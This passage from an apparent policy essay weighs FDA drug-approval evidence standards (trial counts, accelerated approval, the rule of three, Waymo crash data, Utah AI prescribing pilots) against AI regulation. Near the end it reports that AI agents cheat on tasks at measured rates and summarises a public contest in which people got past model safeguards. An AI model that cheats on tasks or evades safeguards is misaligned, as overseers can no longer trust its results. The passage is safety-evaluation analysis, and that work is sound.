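| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |

Requiring a drug to pass two trials instead of one costs more and would reject 19% of the drugs that work instead of 10%. The second trial is most valuable when there was little reason to expect the drug to work. Prasad and Makary argue that such cases are rarer now because scientists understand how most new drugs act on the body. The FDA's draft guidance acknowledges that when scientists do not understand this well, relying on a single trial at the usual level of significance may let through too many useless drugs.

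Most AI systems have no equivalent of a known biological mechanism. The ambulance company can rarely explain why its software ranked one call above another, so two independent trials would be a better default for it. Two tests on the same recorded calls would share the same flaws. Prasad and Makary point out that a poor comparison group can mislead even if a company runs four studies.

A second trial also protects against accidents. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* uses the example of a 4% chance that a supply failure or other mishap spoils a trial's data. Running two independent trials instead of one reduces the chance of having no sound data from 4% to 0.16%.

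The change may be smaller than the announcement suggested. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told the trade publication Regulatory Focus that more than half of approvals already rested on one trial plus supporting evidence (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, objected mainly to how the two officials had made the policy, asking "Was anyone consulted?" European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001 if the results are exceptionally compelling, but in September 2026 their leaders opposed making one trial a "rigid, default position".

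The FDA has also loosened its expectations for treatments made for very few patients, where a conventional trial may be impossible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes a February 2026 draft that sets out how a plausible biological mechanism could support approval of individualised therapies. Software that ranks thousands of calls a month handles too many cases to justify the same exception.

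Makary resigned in May 2026. The June draft guidance supports wider use of single trials but is not final. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reported that Kyle Diamantas, Makary's acting successor, was retreating from those policies. Diamantas has since resigned too, and Sara Brenner is the next acting head (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). Because the statute describes the studies but leaves their number largely to the agency, applicants have to follow the views of whoever runs it. An AI statute could set the default number of studies itself and require the regulator to publish its reasons for accepting fewer.

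### Products already on sale

In 1962, the market included thousands of drugs that the FDA had cleared only for safety. The Act treated them as approved and gave their makers two years before the agency could withdraw them for lack of evidence that they worked. At the FDA's request, the National Academies began reviewing the drugs in April 1966, and their expert panels eventually covered more than 3,400, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*.

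The panels reported in 1969, using ratings that ran from "effective" through "probably" and "possibly effective" to "ineffective", and judged the quality of the evidence poor. The FDA still had to act on each drug, and by 1984 it had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 undecided. Nearly a third of the products had failed, although doctors had prescribed many of them for years. In August 2022 an FDA web page still listed a few proceedings as open, and the agency allowed those drugs to stay on sale.

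The review took so long partly because the deadline only allowed the FDA to begin proceedings and did not itself take any drug off the market, so every delay helped the manufacturer. *The Reason for the Sneezing* (Hall 2025) finds a similar problem with a decongestant in over-the-counter cold remedies. The drug does not work when swallowed, but it was already on sale, so nobody had an incentive to pay for studies showing this.

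For AI systems already in use, permission should expire automatically at the end of the fixed period for rebutting the presumption unless the company has filed its evidence. The regulator could then review the filings in order of possible harm, starting with systems such as those used in ambulance dispatch. If the regulator fell behind, a system whose owner had filed on time could continue under conditions, such as a dispatcher checking each ranking, so that callers did not suddenly lose a service because of the backlog.

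### Accelerated approval as a partial rebuttal

Some trials take years because they measure how long patients survive. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A cancer drug might qualify because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial.

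This is a partial rebuttal, because the company still needs substantial evidence, but only of the drug's effect on the surrogate, and it receives conditional permission while it gathers the rest. When the surrogate is good, patients get an effective drug years sooner. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts, and Prasad and Makary note that national cancer statistics later showed a dramatic change in deaths.

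When a surrogate predicts benefit poorly, a useless drug can stay on sale for years. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth. A larger trial, reported in 2019, found that it did not work, but the company contested withdrawal and the drug stayed approved until 2023. The health department's inspector general found in 2022 that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that about a third of those 104 had missed an original completion date. A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* followed 46 cancer approvals for more than five years and found that only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials.

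Companies have little reason to finish confirmatory trials quickly once they can sell the drug. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and by making it faster to withdraw that approval.

For the ambulance software, agreement with experienced dispatchers is a surrogate for the outcome that matters, whether callers survive. A regulator could grant conditional permission if the software agrees with dispatchers on a fair sample of calls. The regulator should first check that the company has begun a trial measuring what happens to callers, and the permission should end automatically if the results are late. Otherwise the regulator will have to fight to remove a product that dispatch centres have come to rely on.

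### Harm prevented and treatments delayed

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 Act had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably more effective. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. Deaths caused by delayed approval are as hard to count for drugs as they would be for ambulance software.

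Phase 3 trials provide better evidence of what the law prevents. Drugs reach this phase only after looking promising in earlier trials, yet about four in ten go no further. Some stop for commercial reasons, but many fail because they are ineffective or harmful. If phase 2 results were enough to sell a drug, patients would be taking many of these failed drugs, and companies would have less reason to find out which drugs fail.

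This supports requiring a proper trial, but it doesn't justify every delay around the trial. A regulator can shorten its own review and let trials begin quickly without accepting weaker evidence. Unlike most drugs, software can also be out of date by the time a long trial ends. If the trial of the ambulance software took ten years, as drugs do, the presumption would amount to a ban.

### An "FDA for AI"

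Supporters of premarket approval for AI have often pointed to the FDA. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that companies have already broken their voluntary commitments. The most careful assessment of the comparison is *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American research institute that favours strong regulation. It concludes that the FDA's approach suits particular applications of AI much better than it suits the general-purpose models they are built on.

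| | Drug | Ambulance software | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the product stay the same? | Yes | Until the next update | Rarely for long |
| What is it for? | The uses on its label | Ranking emergency calls | Almost anything |
| What outcome would show that it works? | Survival, fewer symptoms | Fewer misranked calls | No single outcome |
| Who can stop a bad result? | Doctors, pharmacists, insurers | A dispatcher, if one is watching | Often only the user |

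The developer of a general-purpose model makes few specific claims that a trial could test, and nobody can list in advance all the harms the model might cause. The closest equivalent in medicine is off-label prescribing, in which a doctor prescribes an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed. But that doctor has a professional duty to the patient. As the AI Now Institute points out, often no one fills this role for AI, and a company or public body may use it on people who never chose it.

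Two of the institute's lessons apply to all kinds of AI. The first is that regulators should ask whether a system works, not only whether it is dangerous, because otherwise they cannot weigh its benefits against its risks. The second is that premarket approval produces knowledge, since much of what doctors know about drugs comes from trials that companies had to run to enter the market. The institute also warns against copying the FDA's funding, which depends partly on fees from the companies it reviews and gives them influence over its budget.

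*Certified Safe* is more optimistic about general-purpose models and takes aircraft certification as its main guide. Under its plan, a developer would need authorisation before starting any training run above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A successful model would receive a document stating how the developer could deploy it and which safeguards had to stay in place.

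Because there is no agreed outcome, the plan has the regulator write a new list of items to test for each model. But *Certified Safe* itself counts two parts of this step among the main unsolved problems: writing a list complete enough to show that a model is ready, and designing experiments that reliably test each item. Until researchers solve these problems, an approval could certify only limited claims, such as that a model resisted a stated set of attacks. Approval also could not wait until release, because a developer can do harm by using a dangerous model internally or failing to protect it from theft. That is a good reason to start supervision during training, which drug regulators do not need to do for a pill still in the laboratory.

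Critics object to the whole approach because of the delays it would cause. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a delayed drug harms patients with one disease, whereas a delayed frontier model could slow progress across the economy. This is a serious objection to requiring approval for every new model, but a weaker one to a rule that covers only listed uses. Under such a rule, the same model would remain available for translating records or finding software flaws while the ambulance company ran its trial.

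In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected instead to the obscure standards of the evaluation process that a White House order on frontier AI had set up. The government had used export controls to keep Anthropic's Claude Fable off the market for weeks, and the model then returned with new restrictions. OpenAI had delayed another model, reportedly at the White House's request. Because of the obscure standards, the institute argued, nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. If that is right, the process caused delays like those of drug approval but lacked a published standard. The 1962 Act lists the grounds for refusing approval, requires the FDA to state its findings when it withdraws an approval, and gives companies a right to appeal.

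### Approving changes in advance

Unlike drugs, software is often updated after approval, and the FDA already has a way to handle this. It regulates AI that diagnoses or treats patients as a medical device, and a significant change to a device normally needs a new application. That requirement would discourage companies from correcting their software, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

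Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a plan describes the changes the company expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If an update stays within the plan and passes the tests, the company can release it without a new application. Any other significant change still needs one.

The ambulance company might plan to retrain its software every month on recent calls. Its plan could require each new version to be tested on calls that were not used to develop it, and to misrank no more than 2 in 1,000 life-threatening calls, both overall and among callers with strong accents. If a version failed, the company would keep using the old one. Replacing the underlying language model with another company's would fall outside the plan, because the new model might make entirely different mistakes.

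The more updates a company tests, the more likely it is that an unsafe one will pass by luck. Suppose each unsafe update has a 2.5% chance of passing. If the company tries twelve in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975^12, or about 26%. The plan should limit the number of attempts, require the company to report failures, and require fresh test calls so that developers cannot gradually fit the software to the test.

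A change plan works only if the applicant controls the changes. If the ambulance software relies on a general-purpose model that its developer updates remotely, the ambulance company may not know that its product has changed. The company would have to get a contract for a fixed version of the model, or test each new version before any caller depended on it.

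## Evidence that can rebut the presumption for a single-purpose system

A developer has the best chance of rebutting a presumption against use when its system does only one job. The ambulance company can specify the task (ranking emergency calls), the people affected (callers to one kind of dispatch centre) and the human comparison (dispatchers who hear the same calls). Since doctors soon learn how ill each caller was, the company and the regulator can also agree on what counts as an error. They must then decide how many calls the software has to rank before its claimed error rate is credible.

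### The rule of three

Suppose the software has a chance p of misranking any one life-threatening call, and each call is independent of the others. The chance that it ranks n such calls without an error is (1 − p)^n. A cautious reviewer looks for the error rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np). So np is about −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, and

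p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the reviewer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that the ambulance software misranks fewer than 2 in 1,000 life-threatening calls takes about 1,500 such calls, all ranked correctly.

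The 95% means that software with an error rate above the limit would produce such a clean run less than one time in twenty, not that the software has a 95% chance of being safe. The 415 correct calls in the earlier calculation were enough to distinguish an error rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000, but by the rule of three they show only that the rate is below about 0.7%.

A single failure makes the trial much longer.

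| Failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,100 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 169,600 |

The company cannot avoid this by correcting the error and keeping its other results, because the corrected software is a new version. It must also set the length of the trial in advance, because adding calls until the figures look good raises the chance of passing by luck above 5%.

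A trial that allows no failures will also often reject good software. If the true error rate is 1 in 1,000, half the permitted maximum, the software has only a 22% chance of handling 1,500 calls without a mistake. A trial of 8,500 calls that allows up to ten mistakes supports the same claim, and the software has about a 76% chance of passing it. A company confident in its product should therefore prefer the longer trial.

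### Test cases that resemble real use

The rule of three is valid only if the test calls are a fair sample of the calls the software will receive. Suppose 90% of real life-threatening calls are clear, and the software misranks 1 in 10,000 of them. The other 10% are muffled or come from a frightened child, and the software misranks 1 in 50 of those. Its overall error rate is then about 2.1 in 1,000, slightly over the maximum. A test on clear calls alone would put the rate at 0.1 in 1,000.

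Repeated tests can mislead in a similar way. If engineers replay 3,000 recordings ten times each with different background noise, they get 30,000 results. But software that misunderstands one version of a call will probably misunderstand the other nine, so the reviewer should count these as closer to 3,000 trials than 30,000.

Small groups need their own samples. If callers with strong accents make up 5% of a 1,500-call trial, only 75 calls come from them. Even if the software makes no errors on those 75 calls, the upper limit on its error rate for that group is 4%, which is twenty times the permitted maximum. A statute that protects particular groups therefore has to require enough calls from each, and the company may have to run the trial in several cities to get them.

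### How far driverless cars have to drive

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. The human rate has changed little since, at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles from 2014 onward (*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

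Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has almost certainly now driven 275 million miles without a human driver, a distance that in 2016 made adequate road testing of a driverless car look impossible. The company reports 271.3 million such miles by the end of June 2026, and its cars drive millions more each week.

Even so, Waymo has not met Kalra and Paddock's condition, because the miles must be free of deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The robotaxi was not to blame, but the death counts because the human death rate also includes crashes in which the driver was blameless. Even if this were the only such death, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test its effect on deaths.

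Less severe crashes are far more common, so they give an answer much sooner. Waymo compares its record to June 2026 with human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

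The first row amounts to about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Three crashes are too few to fix the rate precisely, but its upper limit (7.75/n for three failures) is about 0.03 per million miles, still far below the human rate. The count could rise a little, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this row until it has the police report.

### Making the human comparison fair

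Waymo counts its crashes from reports that American law requires every driverless car operator to file. It calculates human crash rates from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 2.49 in Los Angeles, so comparing with a national average could make the same car look excellent or mediocre depending on where it drives.

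A comparison of crash rates also depends on whether it counts crashes or the vehicles in them. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but would look twice as bad if compared with the figure of one crash in 200. Waymo therefore counts vehicles in crashes for both its robotaxis and human drivers.

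Some choices favour Waymo. For example, it raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of crashes that people do not report to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit these cities. Without the adjustment, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, but Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

Another objection is that an empty car has no occupants to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its measure includes injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy even in an empty car. Since airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, empty cars probably account for little of the difference.

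The average human driver may also be too weak a benchmark, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly addressed this problem. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), it found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The same paper mentions a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover that compared the crash rates of driverless Waymo cars and Uber drivers in San Francisco. Robotaxis most directly replace professional drivers, but according to Waymo, no public data cover these drivers across a wide range of crash outcomes. Waymo also says that comparing its cars with sober drivers is difficult because local estimates of drunk drivers' crashes and mileage are hard to produce.

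Waymo or its partners produced most of these results, so a regulator has reason to want results from other sources. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, published its own study in July 2026. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, was sceptical because data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human ones. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, but Waymo's own figures put the injury-crash rate there 84% below the human benchmark. A regulator should get an explanation for that disagreement before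 approving the cars for Austin.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gives some further support using a different method. It compares the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, using reports from every company that files them. It uses no mileage data, so it cannot show who crashes more often. But if Waymo's figures are right, intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes should make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes, and the paper finds that the two approaches agree.

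### Which claims the mileage supports

The evidence is strong enough to rebut a presumption against Waymo's cars for some stated uses and not for others.

| Claim | Supported by the road data? |
|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than local drivers on city streets where Waymo operates | Yes |
| Fewer crashes with serious injuries on those streets | Yes, although the events are few |
| Fewer deaths | Not yet |
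| Safer on motorways | Not yet; the comparison leaves them out |
| Safer in snow | No; these cities have hardly any |
| The next software version is equally safe | Not without further evidence |
| Another company's cars are safe | No |

Almost every AI product will need fresh evidence for each new software version. Waymo pools data from all the versions it has used, so hundreds of millions of good miles could mask a bad update for a while. By the rule of three, a new version would need at least 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers, but only about 14 million without a serious injury to show that it caused fewer serious injuries. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week could give a regulator the injury evidence in a month or two.

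Until then, the regulator needs evidence from before the release. Waymo tests each version against acceptance criteria and sets out its reasoning in a safety case. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but simulating crashes that human drivers had cannot reveal new kinds that the software might cause. Waymo also says that it does not use its crash comparison to decide whether the cars are "safe enough" and leaves that question to the safety case.

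Waymo could collect 271 million miles of evidence only because the law let its cars on the road first. If a presumption against use had required proof about deaths before the first ride, no company could have supplied it. The law would have needed to grant conditional permission, starting with a small fleet and claims about common, minor crashes.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

Most of the arguments about Waymo concern whether the comparison with human drivers is fair. A randomised trial avoids most of these arguments, because chance alone decides who gets the AI. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* the full results of such a trial, which covered about 106,000 Swedish women who came for breast screening. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk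 scans and two read the high-risk ones.

The radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Interim results showed that they also had 44% fewer readings to do.

The detection rate is an imperfect measure because it can rise even when screening misses just as many cancers. Suppose screening finds 150 cancers and 50 more appear before the next appointment, a detection rate of 75%. If new software also finds 50 tiny tumours that would never have caused symptoms, the rate rises to 80% (200 out of 250), although screening has still missed the same 50 women. For this reason the trial's main measure was interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between screenings.

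There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The study was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse than current practice, and an increase of 18% is within that margin.

The trial would rebut a presumption against AI-supported screening if the statute required performance "no worse than current practice" and accepted a 20% margin, but not if it required proof that fewer cancers are missed. The same trial would have failed with a 10% margin, so the legislature or regulator has to choose the margin before the results are known.

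The trial also supports only the arrangement it tested, in which a radiologist looked at every scan. Its results don't apply to software that clears women without a human reader. The trial covered one AI product in one country, so a hospital with different scanners or less experienced radiologists would need at least a smaller trial of its own.

### Utah's staged permission

Utah is testing AI prescribing with gradually less involvement from doctors. State law normally requires a licence to practise medicine. Under a special state programme, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in October 2026 in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. The AI may choose only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and anything else goes to a clinician.

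Nolla described three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician.

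To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's medical adviser as saying that the second stage covers about 500 further patients, which would make 600 in all.)

Utah set stricter numerical requirements for another pilot, in which a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions. The AI must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidality or mania. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The table shows what these numbers would prove if every case went well.

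| Clean cases | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of seeing no case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 90% |
| 500 (Nolla, second stage) | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 (Legion, both stages) | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A hundred cases without a rejection would therefore prove little, and Nolla's test does not require even that. It requires 95% agreement, so physicians could reject five of the first hundred prescriptions, and the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as about 10%. The lack of serious side effects in the first stage is also weak evidence about the AI, because two doctors could have stopped each bad prescription.

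Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If the AI made no prescribing errors in those cases, and they resembled real patients, the tests would lower the upper limit for the rate of prescribing errors to 0.03%. The tests could not show how patients reacted to the treatment, because no patient receives the AI's prescription in a test on past cases.

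The last stage would catch a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were wrong, a 10% sample would have a 59% chance of missing all five. Patients' complaints about side effects would reveal some of the errors.

This is a reasonable tradeoff for a mild skin cream. The likely harm is a rash, the patient can message a physician at any time, and patients who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment benefit. The same numbers would be unacceptable for the ambulance software, because after 500 calls without an error, the true error rate could still be three times the permitted maximum, and a misranked caller may die before any weekly review.

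The state has kept some control over the arrangement. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months, covers only the activities in the company's proposal and forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's outputs. It states that the permission is not an endorsement and provides for state-vetted outside auditors. Outside auditing is important because the company has a stake in how often its physicians agree with its software. Physicians may also approve a reasonable-looking prescription that they would not have written. A better test would have them write their own before they see the AI's.

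Utah's earlier pilot shows that officials can disagree about when the evidence is sufficient. In January 2026, Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The AI office declined. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. That review addresses the concern only for the first stage, so a statute should specify whose approval a company needs before the review ends.

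### When nobody agrees on the outcome

Both sides can recognise a crash, a tumour or a rash. Many AI uses that worry legislators have no outcome that both sides can recognise, or the records of that outcome are distorted.

Suppose an employer uses software to choose 100 people from 1,000 applicants, and a year later managers rate 90 of them as good employees. By those ratings, 10% of the hires were mistakes, but the employer doesn't know how the 900 people it turned down would have performed. If 300 of them would have done equally well, the software made another 300 mistakes that the employer has no record of. The managers' ratings may also reflect the same prejudices that made the legislature cautious about hiring software.

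An employer with many similar vacancies, such as a call centre, could hire a random sample of rejected applicants and see how they perform. That would supply the missing data on rejected applicants, but it would not settle what a good employee is. One manager may value speed and another patience with customers, and software that selects fast workers may reject patient ones.

A vendor can still prove the narrower claim that its software's decisions rarely depend on whether an applicant's name sounds male or female. It could submit pairs of applications that differ only in that respect. If the software treated both applications alike in all of 1,500 representative pairs, the vendor could conclude by the rule of three that the name changes fewer than 2 in 1,000 decisions. This result should not rebut a presumption that the software discriminates in general, because the software might still reject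 people with career gaps, who are more often women.

Predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen, has a worse problem, because the forecasts can affect the records used to test them. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 drug offences a year, but police patrol the first twice as heavily and record 100 offences there and 50 in the second. Software trained on those records forecasts twice as many offences in the first district. The police again send twice as many patrols there and record twice as many offences, so the forecast appears correct. More years of these records would increase confidence in the forecast without correcting the error.

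In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied a published policing algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

Some crimes, such as car theft, are easier to count. Most owners report a stolen car whether or not a patrol is nearby, because their insurers require it, so a developer could fairly test forecasts of car theft. The developer would still have to show that sending patrols to the forecast locations reduced theft, and even if it did, residents might reasonably object to being stopped more often. Before any company pays for a trial, the statute should therefore name the outcome that counts and a source of data on it that neither the applicant nor the system's user controls. If legislators cannot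 agree on an outcome, they should decide themselves whether to allow the use, because a regulator would have no standard for judging the evidence.

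## Evidence that can rebut the presumption for a general-purpose model

The ambulance company has only one kind of error to count, while the developer of a general-purpose model has to consider everything people might do with it, including causing harm on purpose. If the model works only inside the dispatch software, the regulator can test it as part of a single-purpose system. Assessment is harder when the developer offers the model to the public, especially as an agent, which carries out tasks by itself using files, tools and websites.

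### Why an ordinary trial is not enough

A trial of dispatch software works because the test calls can be a fair sample of real ones, but nobody can draw a fair sample of a general-purpose model's uses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers build an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover what a model can do after training it. The model's abilities can change again when a user connects it to new tools.

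Some users will also try to make the model do harm. In November 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to get past AI models' safeguards. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8% of the attempts worked. About three-quarters of the contestants never succeeded, so the average user's results are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker can do.

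The worst failures may be too rare to turn up in a trial. Suppose one conversation in 10 million contains an odd combination of words that makes a model behave dangerously. A test of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the public has 100 million conversations a day with the model, the combination will come up about ten times a day. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls such inputs "black swans".

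Evidence about a model also goes out of date quickly. Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks, and it found a rate of 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for the later Opus 5.5. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, with reports dated six days apart, scored 18.6% and 8.0%. The later model cheated less in both pairs, so a regulator who relied on the earlier result would have overstated its cheating rate by a factor of two or three. The next model could also cheat more than the one before it, and an earlier result would then understate the rate.

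### The parts of a safety case

Developers of general-purpose models therefore need a way to combine many kinds of imperfect evidence. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues adapted one such method, the safety case, to advanced AI; six British industries already used it. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers should have to show that their activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator. This is in effect a presumption against use, because the developer bears the burden of persuasion. The paper's example thresholds include a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unexpected economic shock.

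Suppose a developer wants to offer a chat model to the public for six months. The regulator mainly worries that the model could help someone make a biological weapon that kills thousands of people.

| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is either true or false | Over six months, version 4 of the model, available only on the developer's own servers, has less than a 0.1% chance of leading to such an attack |
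| Argument | The reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim | Few people will try, the filters will stop most of them, and most of the others will fail anyway |
| Evidence | Facts that support the argument | Official estimates of how many people would try, tests of the filters, laboratory studies with novices |
| Assumptions | Conditions that must hold for the argument to work | Nobody steals the model, it does not change, and real attackers are no more skilled than the testers |

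Suppose the evidence suggests that 20 people will seriously try, that each has a 5% chance of getting past the filters, and that anyone who does has a 1% chance of succeeding because of the model's help. The chance of an attack is then about 20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01, or 1%. This is ten times the limit, so the claim fails.

The developer could still rebut the presumption with better filters. They would have to stop 99.5% of attempts instead of 95%, and by the rule of three the developer could show this with about 600 expert attacks that all failed. Meeting the 1 in 100,000 threshold would require filters that stop 99.995% of attempts, and showing that would take about 60,000 attacks that all failed.

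The least reliable figure is the 1% chance of success, because nobody can ethically test it by letting people build weapons. If the true figure is 10%, the risk is about ten times higher, however well the filters did in tests. The assumptions matter just as much. If someone steals the model and runs it without filters, the chance of an attack rises to about 18%. A developer that lets anyone download its model already faces that risk, so it cannot rely on filters.

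Clymer and colleagues set out a longer procedure for real systems. The developer defines the whole system and the outcomes it must avoid, justifies its assumptions about the setting, and divides the system into parts. The developer then assesses the risk from each part alone and from the parts acting together. Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers also read a "risk case", the argument that the system is dangerous.

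Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it behaves well although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. They expect developers to move through these arguments in that order as models improve. They list sixteen examples and give none of them full marks for being practical, strong and usable with very powerful systems.

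The main kinds of evidence differ in which harms they can help rule out. A rough grading looks like this:

| Evidence | What a good result can show | Common harms | Catastrophic harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests finding no dangerous capability | Skilled testers could not get the model to do it | Moderate | Good for a weak model, poor for a leading one |
| Safeguard tests | Known attacks rarely succeed | Good | Weak |
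| Deployment records | Users have seldom suffered the harm so far | Good if someone looks for it | Weak |
| Outside audits | The developer's evidence is genuine and complete | Depends on that evidence | Depends on that evidence |
| Interpretability | The model is not hiding something that its answers fail to reveal | Weak | Promising but unproven |

### Tests that find no dangerous capability

To argue that a model cannot help cause a catastrophe, a developer first asks a red team (people who act as attackers) how it might do so. The red team then designs easier "proxy tasks" that any model able to carry out those plans could also do. If the model fails these tasks even after extra training on them, it probably cannot carry out the plans either.

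Success on these tasks is strong evidence of danger, but a model may fail because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it too little time or left out a tool that a real attacker would use. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the non-profit evaluator METR, lists full elicitation among the intentions companies state in their policies. A regulator would need to see how hard the testers actually tried, including how much time and money they spent.

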